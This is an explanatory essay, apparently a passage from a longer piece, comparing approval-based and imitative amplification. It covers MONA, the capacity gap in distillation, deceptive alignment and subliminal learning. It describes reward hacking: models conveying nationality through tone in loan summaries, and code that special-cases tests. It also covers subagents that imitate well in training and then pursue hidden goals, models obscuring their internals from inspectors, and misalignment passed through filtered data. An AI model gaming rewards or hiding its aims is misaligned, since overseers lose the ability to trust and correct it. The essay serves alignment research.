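These results support the basic claim well, but the language model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to contain an exploit. They also tried a fourth setting, in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, but ordinary reinforcement learning never converged on the expected collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. It is still unclear how much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary tasks. When a reader of the post asked for a test of this, Shah said that they had tried more realistic settings, but had found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

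### What the overseer can look at

Approval in advance works only if the rating doesn't depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, then using the result in place of the original rating. The model being trained was still myopic, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to make the rewarded decision.

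In the comments on the post, Shah still recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

The more the rating depends on outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, because people can often judge plans they could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the overseer should usually estimate instead how useful the action will be if the model continues the task.

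The overseer could also get help from a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. This can reintroduce the problem. Traders might notice that a loan summary conveys nationality, correctly predict that it will earn a high reward, and bid up its price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

An amplified overseer could fail in the same way. If H asks copies of M whether a summary will lead to a rewarded decision, they may correctly answer yes. To avoid this failure, H has to ask *why*, and the copies have to give an explanation that H can understand. Amplification can provide the foresight MONA needs, but better forecasts without explanations could make the result less safe.

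One commenter on the post suggested that the judges be copies of the agent with more time to think, as in iterated amplification. Another proposed having AI debaters help a human compare possible next steps. The human would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even a correct one. This would keep the plans understandable but also train the model away from some good ideas.

### How much better than imitation?

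Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on imitation. Suppose the overseer rates each action by the total reward a particular expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. A model that always takes the action with the best combination of immediate reward and rating will earn at least as much in total as a perfect copy of the expert. This is because the expert's own action is always an option, and the model departs from it only for one that scores at least as well.

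The guarantee concerns measured reward, which may differ from what we want. MONA also provably produces behaviour that is optimal for the original reward if the ratings perfectly forecast what an optimal agent would earn. If that reward can be exploited, the optimal behaviour may be to exploit it. The protection therefore comes from an overseer who approves only plans that they understand and want. Judging plans this way is a different skill from forecasting reward.

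The same protection limits what the model can learn. AlphaGo's Move 37 baffled top players during the 2016 match against Lee Sedol but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because a human overseer would not have seen its value in advance. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and suggested better monitoring instead. They developed MONA mainly for future systems whose exploits people might be unable to detect.

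*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the ratings come from a learned model. Heath first checked the released results for a neural network version of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning had led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with ideal ratings had led to no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal ratings with two simple classifiers, one trained to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

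The best agent trained in this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to hack. The agent had also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath acknowledges that longer training might either make the agent competent or bring back the hacking.

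### Exploits that remain

MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as a persuasive but wrong transit plan. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers had to add a separate penalty on long programs to remove the incentive to do this. In their formal analysis, too, MONA removes the model's incentive to influence later rewards but not its incentive to influence the current rating.

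Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because single steps are usually easier to judge and have less scope to do harm. That depends on the size of the step. A person can probably judge "click this button", but "write the software that controls the trains" could contain a serious exploit. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which may be very restrictive for highly capable systems.

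Removing the incentive for a behaviour also does not guarantee that it will disappear. The action that looks best at each step might set up a later exploit by accident, or a model might pursue long-term aims that its training never rewarded. The researchers think an accidental exploit is much less dangerous than one that training has searched for.

### Keeping the approval, rejecting the amplification

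Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks approval-directed agents might be a good idea but that iterated amplification will not produce them. He doubts the algorithms used in iterated amplification could lead to radically superintelligent AI, partly because he thinks a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning. He therefore tries to separate the idea of approval from Christiano's method for implementing it.

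Two problems remain, both of which Demski raised in 2018. The first is that a real person cannot evaluate every plan. Byrnes points out that people consider several plans per second, so an AI doing useful work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Many of those plans would also be in terms no person could read. The agent would need a learned stand-in for the human, and it is unclear what would happen when the stand-in's judgement differed from the human's.

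MONA reduces this problem because the overseer rates only the actions the model takes during training, not every plan it considers. But large training runs would probably still need a reward model, and Heath's classifiers show that even a simple task can be hard to teach this way.

The second problem is that the stand-in limits what the agent can do. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider a plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. A copy of today's human supervisor would not understand the phrase, so it could not judge the plan. Christiano's solution to this problem was amplification, but Byrnes needs a different one.

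He looks for one in human pride. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but would not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. When Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the plan feels bad even if he is sure it would succeed. Byrnes thinks this shows that approval of plans can shape the behaviour of a generally intelligent mind, at least some of the time. He suggests something similar might work in an AI designed to learn as the brain does.

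One commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it differed from what was good, since the admired person might be fictional or long dead. Byrnes replied that he was studying how this kind of motivation works, not proposing to copy it directly into an AI. He says he has no plan for building a safe system from it and does not know whether the analogy will solve either problem.

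## What happens when the model cannot copy the overseer?

If a model cannot match its overseer, imitation training produces the closest behavior the model can manage, which may be useless. Christiano considered this a serious flaw in imitation, and it was one reason he moved towards approval-based training.

### The robot that stacks blocks too slowly

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't work that fast. It can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or let the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does.

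We would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does that, so by many natural measures the best imitation is to fail every time. Suppose the person did stack slowly once in 10,000 trials. The robot's KL divergence from the person is the average, over what the robot does, of ln(robot's probability / person's probability). If the robot always fails, this is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. If it always succeeds slowly, it is ln(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats. The last column of the table assumes a rater who gives 0.9 to a slow success and 0 to a collapse.

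| What the robot does | KL divergence from the person (nats) | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fails half the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 5.4 | 0.45 |
| Always stacks slowly | 9.2 | 0.9 |

The closest match is to fail 99.8% of the time, because the person fails 500 times as often as they stack slowly. Slow stacking would be the better imitation only if the person did it more often than they failed.

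The loss in imitative amplification measures the mismatch in the other direction, averaging over what the person does. This loss is infinite if the robot has no chance of stacking quickly. If we give the robot some tiny, fixed chance of doing so, the loss is finite, and the best split of the remaining probability is again 99.8% failure and 0.2% slow success.

Approval training does not have this problem because it compares only actions the robot can take. Quick stacking might score higher, but the robot never does it, so it doesn't affect the training.

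The example also weakens the main safety argument for imitation, which is that the model will never do anything its overseer wouldn't do. Here, the robot is useful only if it does something the person doesn't. When a model can't match its overseer, its behavior depends on the details of how training approximates that impossible target. In another version of the example, Christiano suggests that the robot would probably copy the person's fast movements and knock the tower over every time. Similarly, a weak M might reproduce the confident tone of the overseer's transit report but get the costs wrong.

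One reply in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* accepts that an imitator could fail like this if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction poorly, but argues that it would still learn whatever human abilities it can. On this view, wanting it to solve the task some other way amounts to wishing for a safe and more capable AI, which nobody yet knows how to build. This is a reasonable defence of imitation as a cautious choice, but it doesn't solve the problem of the robot, which is able to stack the blocks but learns not to.

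### Why amplification makes this worse

Amplification gives M a better overseer to imitate than an unaided person. But a better overseer is also harder to copy.

Early in training this may not matter, since Amp(M) is only slightly better than M and M can catch up. Eventually, though, a model of fixed size will reach the limit of what it can learn, and Amp(M) will probably still be better than M. One copy is then being trained to do what took ten copies and a person, and it can't learn to do that with more training.

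In statistics, a learner is *misspecified* if no setting of its weights reproduces its target. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error.

Training can also make the error much larger than it needs to be. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that learn to predict an expert's text one word at a time. They measure the mismatch using squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 2. If the model can represent the expert, the error shrinks with more data and need not grow with the length of the text. If it can't, and the best available model is at distance ε², training may choose a model at a distance of roughly:

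*ε² × length of the text, up to a maximum of order 1*

For example, with 1,000-word answers, the best available model might have an error of 0.0001, while training finds one with an error of around 0.1. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up a separate loss for each word has this weakness in the worst case. Methods that avoid it exist in theory but require too much computation to be practical.

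The result does not apply to approval training, because an approval score covers the whole answer. But approval training has its own difficulty in finding good answers.

### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

Wei Dai explained the move in a comment to Hubinger, drawing mostly on their emails with Christiano and Saunders in September 2019. Dai gave two main reasons, apart from Saunders's belief that approval could be outer aligned too.

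The first was Christiano's worry that imitative amplification had a big problem once the overseer's capacity exceeded that of the kind of model being trained. He thought getting as close as possible to HCH would not give good results without a sophisticated notion of "close". For example, when the block-stacking robot fails, its behaviour is close to the person's in KL divergence but not in any sense we care about.

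Saunders wrote that approval was also easier to test with people, partly because of the size of the trees needed to complete a task and partly because experimenters could use human experts who knew everything in the tree.

*What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) describes the corresponding change in Ought's experiments. Participants had been breaking a task into easier tasks, delegating those and combining the solutions, which Ought calls *factored generation*. From March 2019 they instead broke down the evaluation of an expert's work, which Ought calls *factored evaluation*. In one design, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read only 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each question another judge chose between the experts'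 answers in the same way.

This helps explain Saunders's remark. An expert who has read the review can give a good answer immediately, so the tree of people only has to check it. In factored generation, the tree has to build the answer from fragments, which may take many more people.

Approval-based amplification is easier to test, which is a good reason to study it first, but that doesn't make it safer. Saunders himself still preferred imitation where possible.

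### Do language models learn less from stronger teachers?

A similar problem occurs in ordinary distillation, where a student model trains on solutions written by a teacher model. A stronger teacher sometimes produces a weaker student. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters and solutions from a teacher with 3 billion. In the other, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote long solutions with a lot of reflection and the other wrote short ones. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

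| Student's parameters | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 39.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.5 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The smallest students did better with the weaker teacher and shorter solutions, while the larger ones did better with the stronger teacher and longer solutions.

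Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested every combination of 11 teacher models and five student models. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1 on the mathematics tests, and Qwen-3-8B scored 82.5. Yet a 3-billion-parameter student scored 29.6 after learning from DeepSeek-R1 and 34.2 after learning from Qwen-3-8B. A 14-billion-parameter student did slightly better with DeepSeek-R1, scoring 77.1 against 74.6 with Qwen-3-8B. Size does not explain all the results, since students generally did badly with the GPT-OSS models, perhaps because those models' style of reasoning was unfamiliar to them.

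A teacher's style can affect how well a student learns, even when two teachers are about equally accurate. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter teachers with accuracies of 58.98% and 58.92%. Replacing the first with the second, which had learned to write more concisely, reduced the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. A short argument may leave out steps that a smaller model needs.

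But Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found a problem with Li and colleagues' set-up. They tested the students before and after distillation, and in most cases distillation had made them worse. The comparison therefore mostly shows which teacher harmed the students less. It also used only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

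Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose reasoning tasks on which the students had much more to learn. Training on solutions from a 14-billion or a 72-billion-parameter teacher reliably helped on 11 of these tasks, and eight of those showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared short and long solutions instead, only two of ten tasks showed signs of a gap. If one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's. This was largely because the better teacher solved more problems and so provided more training examples. When both teachers provided the same number, most of the advantage disappeared.

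*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Stronger teachers helped students of every size, but students did not always gain the most when the gap between teacher and student was largest.

The capacity gap therefore occurs in some cases but not all, and it seems worst for very small students. None of these experiments used an amplified overseer. Li and colleagues and Kajitsuka and colleagues also used problems with known answers, so they could discard wrong solutions. If an amplified overseer answered questions nobody could check, its mistakes would stay in the training data.

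### What reduces the gap?

Li and colleagues got better results by mixing easy and hard examples. Their 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when a fifth of its training solutions were long and the rest short, compared with 40.3 for long solutions alone and 43.4 for short ones alone.

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to pick suitable solutions in advance. The student learns little from solutions it already finds very likely, and it has trouble learning from ones that are too strange. The best solutions contain words the student would rarely choose but that still rank fairly high among its options. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the average rank of a solution's words by their average surprisal, the −log of the probability the student gives them. Lower ratios are better, and the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with how well students performed after training.

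Another approach is to increase the difficulty gradually. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses *progressive distillation*, in which a student learns from weaker teachers first and stronger ones later. *TAID* (2025) describes a method that moves gradually towards a single teacher. Students trained with this method kept improving as the teacher got larger, while two standard methods gave inconsistent results.

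Iterated amplification is already gradual, because the overseer improves with the model. The gap in any one round should be far smaller than the gap between a model with 72 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion. A gradual approach helps M reach its limit, but it can't help M copy an overseer beyond that limit. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher assesses the student's own attempts word by word, changes what counts as a close match and may help more.

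### An overseer that simplifies its answers

Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its behaviour, as an adult does when teaching a child. It could do this by trial and error, making the lessons harder until M stops learning well and then backing off. It could also try a different way of improving at the task and check whether M can learn that. Christiano did not reply to this suggestion in the email discussion, but elsewhere he has warned that finding a way to do a task that is within M's abilities may be much harder than just doing the task, because it may require a deep understanding of M's limitations.

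*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, traced each of the student robot's failures to something in the teacher's behaviour and then changed the teacher. For instance, the teacher sometimes paused for 13 to 25 steps, but the student planned only eight steps ahead, so the student stalled. The teacher also opened its gripper abruptly. The student did this slightly too early, and the jolt turned the object by 12 to 15 degrees when the task allowed only 10.

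A correction can also create a new problem. Some added demonstrations showed the gripper rising 2 cm before grasping an object, while the original ones showed it going straight down. In 48 of its 83 failures, the student did something between the two and hovered just above the object. An overseer that changes its methods to help M would have to change them consistently.

The teacher can also learn to be easy to copy. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) tests a method that penalises the teacher for reaching situations where the student can't match its actions. This narrowed the gap between teacher and student compared with training the teacher separately, which let the teacher rely on information the student didn't have.

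A language model can easily simplify too much when teaching a weaker one. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, first trained a 3-billion-parameter teacher to write more like its 0.5-billion-parameter student. The student's accuracy on questions about dates initially rose from 30.2% to 38.5%. As training continued, however, the teacher picked up the student's mistakes. The teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and the student's fell to 29.0%.

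Lei and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for correct answers as well as for staying close to the student. Averaged over four benchmarks, the teacher's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 69.4% and the student's from 39.2% to 45.5%. They also had to penalise unnecessary length, because the teacher could match the student more closely by writing repetitive text with little content.

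The reward for correctness seems essential here, but an amplified overseer would often have no answer key to base it on. Somebody would then have to judge whether a simplified answer was still good enough. This brings back some of the difficulty of approval-based amplification, though the judge only has to assess the overseer's answers, and the overseer isn't trying to exploit anyone.

### Meeting halfway

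Christiano's own proposal has the human and the model adjust to each other. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes a game with three players:

- **Hugh**, the human, always does the task, and tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- **Arthur**, the AI in training, knows nothing about the task and tries to make his work look like Hugh's.
- **Eva**, another AI, tries to tell which work is whose.

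Suppose the task is stacking blocks. At first Hugh stacks quickly and Arthur lets the pile collapse, so Eva can easily tell them apart. Hugh has to succeed, so he can't let his pile collapse to match Arthur's, but he can slow down. Arthur can then match him by stacking slowly. If Eva can no longer tell them apart, Arthur has learned the task, although nobody rewarded him for succeeding.

The result may be worse if the human cannot adapt. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which Hugh, the human, sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human. The AI then keeps trying to get stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score some other way. Hugh can fix this by noticing Eva's rule and no longer collecting stars.

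Arthur can learn from the game only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur will not learn to move. More exactly, the game fails if Eva can divide the successful methods into two groups, one with no method Hugh can learn and the other with no method Arthur can learn. The result may be much weaker than either player alone, so Christiano would still need something like amplification to build on it.

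The advantage is that Arthur never searches for an action that has a particular effect on the world or that a rater will like. Only Hugh thinks about how to do the task. If Hugh would never do something catastrophic, and Eva is clever enough to recognise a catastrophe, Arthur has an incentive to avoid one because Eva could use it to tell him from Hugh.

But the game assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. For block stacking this is easy. For a transit plan, Eva might not notice that Arthur's cost estimate is wrong, and Arthur could then pass for Hugh with a bad plan. Hugh must also understand how Eva makes her decisions well enough to adapt to them, and he may need AI help of his own to do that. Christiano has said it is not at all clear whether the proposal can work. The reply in *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests that the proposal may combine the worst of both worlds, or at least do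 no better than imitation.

### Can a model copy the ability to learn?

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a model might copy people's answers well and still fail to copy how people learn. He imagines an AI system that learns an Atari game by trial and error, starting from random play and updating its weights as it improves. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, learns to predict the system's next move from a million steps of this process. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

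Byrnes does not think the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies it had never seen. The original system improves because a learning rule changes its weights. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce millions of those changes in its temporary internal activity. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this because it could consider every possible program, including the original learning algorithm. Training a real transformer can only find the transformer closest to that algorithm. This is another example of the capacity gap, in which the model can't copy a process of learning.

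He thinks the same is true of people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not at imitating how Joe changes during that month. At least, it could not imitate those changes in a way that would extend to someone spending years building a completely new field.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a model can write notes to itself, so that what it works out in one step is available at the start of the next. Byrnes replied that the model still has to read those notes with unchanged weights. He thinks that if it had never encountered linear algebra, it could not learn the subject from any notes in the short computation it does before writing each word. The commenter answered that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, even if the process was messy and inefficient.

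Others thought the limitation came from transformers, not from imitation. One of them trained a small network with a persistent memory to imitate a simple learning algorithm for 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning successfully until step 100. This task is much easier than the ones Byrnes has in mind. He accepts that such a network could in principle imitate a large learning system, but doubts that anyone could train it to do so in practice.

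Another reply was that it might be enough for developers to periodically train a model on its own conclusions. This reply is the most relevant to iterated amplification, which updates M's weights in every round. Byrnes doubts that a closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into itself. When a commenter cited a new AI system for mathematics as evidence that it could, Byrnes noted that the system relied on a program to check its proofs, and said that time would tell.

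Approval training avoids part of the problem, since M can discover things by trial and error that no overseer has demonstrated. But M also stops learning under approval training when developers freeze its weights.

Imitative amplification may not need M to copy years of learning if every human in the tree works only briefly. Byrnes accepts that future models might reproduce what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, because people learn very little in a minute. But then no one in the tree would have spent years on the problem, and it is unclear whether splitting up questions can replace that experience.

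## Which variant is more likely to produce a model with hidden aims?

Approval training seems more likely to give a model a reason to deceive its overseer, because deception can raise its score. Imitation gives less reason to deceive, but it can pass on unwanted traits the model already has, even through text that looks harmless.

Both problems concern inner alignment, or whether a trained model pursues what its training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from a much simpler system. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, but its behaviour looked the same either way as long as the coin stayed there. A more capable model might behave well in training because it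 has an aim of its own and knows that developers would change it if it acted on that aim too early. This is known as *deceptive alignment*.

### Does approval reward deception?

The simple argument for imitation is that a good copy of the overseer won't deliberately do what the overseer wouldn't. If the overseer would never hide a cost overrun in a transit plan, a model that hides one is a bad copy, and its loss goes up. Under approval training, hiding the overrun may get the model a high score.

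Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a model that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person.

Hubinger worries more generally that approval could make M more prone to deception, since it directly rewards M for fooling the human. In his versions of both variants, Amp(M) also inspects M for signs of deception, partly with tools that reveal some of the network's internal workings. M could become more likely to hide facts during these inspections. If the inspection affects M's score, M might also learn to make its internal workings harder to read. The model would then be less safe, and developers would have more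 trouble detecting the problem.

But the inspector, Amp(M), is partly made of M. Approval training rewards M for giving the human helpful information, so Amp(M) might become more capable and better at spotting deception. Hubinger does not say which effect would be larger. Both could happen at once if copies of M became very good at finding ordinary mistakes but still did not help the human detect the tricks they had all learned.

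Some supporters of approval think its myopic form carries about the same risk of deceptive alignment as imitation. They would rather train a smaller model with approval than a larger one with imitation to get the same performance, because they think size itself adds danger. Others think changing the objective is riskier than making the model larger. No experiment described here compares the two options at equal capability.

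### Could copying a planner produce a more dangerous planner?

People make plans, so a model that copies human decisions well will probably learn something like human planning. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that the model is unlikely to learn exactly the right version. For instance, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the model might learn a similar process without the limit. That process could have dangerous goals that the person never had. Krueger is very uncertain how much this matters. He notes that small copying errors may be harmless, and that developers could restrict training to kinds of model that don't plan.

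Suppose the overseer counts only the first 30 years of a transit line's benefits, and M learns to count them forever. If a line costs $40 million and brings benefits of $1 million a year, the overseer rejects it because 30 years of benefits total only $30 million, but M accepts it. If the training questions include lines like this one, the mistake will raise M's loss. If every line in training wears out after 20 years, the two rules always agree, and training might well produce the simpler rule, which has no time limit.

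Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler one. They reply that an imitator has to fit all its data. A model that acts like a human in most situations and like an optimal planner in a few would be more complicated than one that always acts like a human. The imitator could learn to always plan optimally only if every example were optimal, and people couldn't assemble such a dataset because they can't tell which actions are optimal.

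They also think the argument depends on confusing human thoroughness with optimal planning. A thorough person might agonise for hours over the wording of a paper. An optimal planner might take over the world first, to make sure that nothing interferes with the paper. No human has ever worked like that, so the imitator's training data contains plenty of evidence against it. The two ideas may be close together inside the network, but this doesn't support the argument, because training selects a model for how well it fits the data itself, not for how well a similar model would.

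These objections apply less to the 30-year example, because a single rule with no time limit fits all the training questions. But that rule leads only to some odd transit decisions. To become dangerous, M would also have to lose the caution, laziness and respect for other people that show up throughout human behaviour, and the variety of the data should help prevent that.

The reply is weaker for amplification, because Cohen and Hutter are writing about imitating an unaided human. After enough rounds, an amplified overseer may do things that no person has ever done, so there is no human record to compare M with. The overseer may also pick the best plan from a thousand drafts, which would make M's training data much more heavily optimised than ordinary human behaviour. Amplification also makes one objection to Cohen and Hutter's general argument more serious. No human has taken over the world,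 but none has had a realistic chance to, so we don't know what people would do with that much power.

### Behaving like Bob without trying to

Hubinger prefers imitation, but he does not think that human-like behaviour shows that a model is safe. Suppose developers train M to imitate Bob, and its answers look just like his. Hubinger thinks M probably does not aim to imitate Bob, but has some other objective that happened to produce Bob-like answers in training. Giving Bob a thousand copies of M would then be very different from giving him a thousand copies of himself. Hubinger thinks a model that really was trying to imitate an amplified Bob could be safe if it cared only about its own outputs and not about their effects on the world, but developers could not tell from behaviour alone that they had such a model.

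Deceptive alignment is the most worrying case. In Cohen and Hutter's version, an imitator contains a *subagent*, a part that has goals and chooses what the model outputs. The subagent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training will change it if it imitates badly, and that its outputs will affect the world once developers deploy the model. So it imitates well throughout training and pursues its own goals afterwards.

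Cohen and Hutter first question where these beliefs would come from. A subagent would develop only if it helped the model predict what a human would do next. Those predictions require an understanding of the outside world, but not of how the subagent's own outputs affect that world. The subagent has never seen its outputs have any effect there, and it can predict just as well while assuming that its environment ends with the current prediction. A subagent that plans for what happens after training therefore needs extra beliefs that do nothing to improve its predictions. It also needs a view about what counts as "itself", which it could not work out from physics alone.

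Even if such a subagent did appear, they think training would gradually remove it. To imitate well, the network must also contain a part that works out what the human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time. This job is so trivial that training should replace the subagent with something simpler, or reuse its weights to improve the imitation. The subagent can't easily prevent this, because it can choose only whether to approve the answer, and that one choice can't control how each update changes a huge number of weights.

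Cohen and Hutter are less sure of this second argument because it depends on how the network is built. If the subagent and the imitating part share weights, training can't simply remove one of them. They still expect the subagent to decay, much as a skill would in a network that learned to name both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures only, the network will gradually get worse at naming artists.

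The first argument also seems weaker for amplification. Copies of M answer the human's subquestions, and the human's next question often depends on their answers. M's inputs can therefore contain evidence that its outputs affect something outside itself. A language model's training data may also include a lot of text about how developers train and deploy language models. Both facts make the necessary beliefs easier to acquire, though neither gives M a hidden goal.

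The second argument doesn't carry over well to approval training, because M doesn't need a part that works out what a human would write, and a part that plans how to get a high score is useful in every update. Training would strengthen this planner, though not necessarily any aims that extend beyond the current answer. Cohen and Hutter's warning is about reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, so it doesn't directly apply to an approval-trained model that gets one score for one answer.

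### Can harmless-looking text carry a hidden trait?

Imitation can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, lay out the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
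2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student model trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also found that students could inherit misalignment from a teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

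The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model, and a toy example shows why. Imagine a network with two weights, both starting at zero. Its number output is the sum of the weights, and its liking for cats is the second weight. The teacher comes to like cats when its second weight rises to 0.10, which also raises its number output to 0.10. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match only the numbers, which raises both its weights to 0.05. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and it likes cats half as much as the teacher. In a student from a different base, the liking for cats might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect numbers, so training would not change it.

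More generally, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to the weights. The teacher's outputs shift by JΔ. If the student reduces its squared error on those outputs, then to a first approximation:

*student's first update = step size × JᵀJΔ*

*overlap between this update and Δ = step size × |JΔ|²*

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait in its first step, whatever the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues' theory covers a single step from shared starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence, from a network trained on handwritten digits, that the explanation holds over many steps. For language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the student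 mainly learns a direction in its internal activity that matches the one behind the teacher's bias.

Amplification easily meets the shared-base condition because the overseer contains copies of M. If M already has an unwanted trait, its subanswers could carry that trait into the next round of training even if the human reads and approves every word. The human's own writing might dilute the effect, but less so when a model generates most of the data in the human's place, as in the 2018 experiments.

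Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether the effect depends on who writes the text. They made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. A student built from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then learned from a teacher on harmless questions. In one version, the student copied the teacher's answers after a filter removed any that looked misaligned. In the other, the student wrote the answers, and the teacher only supplied the probability it assigned to each word. The table shows how often the students later gave coherent but misaligned answers. The teachers did so 83.3% of the time, and the original model 6.7%.

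| | Trained on general questions | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student copies the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher scores each word the student writes | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The general questions included requests for advice, and the filter might have missed slightly bad answers to these. The mathematics results are therefore probably better evidence of hidden transfer. They are much lower, although those students had over six times as many examples in each pass through the data. In a related test, the researchers also filtered the student's own answers before each update and discarded 15–20% of them, but this did not reduce the misalignment.

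In the second row, the student writes and the teacher scores, as in approval training, but the student is still learning to imitate because the score measures how likely the teacher would be to write each word. A single approval score for the whole answer probably conveys much less information that could pass on a hidden trait. The experiment doesn't test this, but it does show that M can pick up an overseer's traits without training on the overseer's text.

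The effect also works in the other direction. When Askin and colleagues had an aligned teacher train misaligned students, all their methods brought the students close to the original model's level of alignment. An overseer with good values might therefore correct M in ways nobody could see in the text either.

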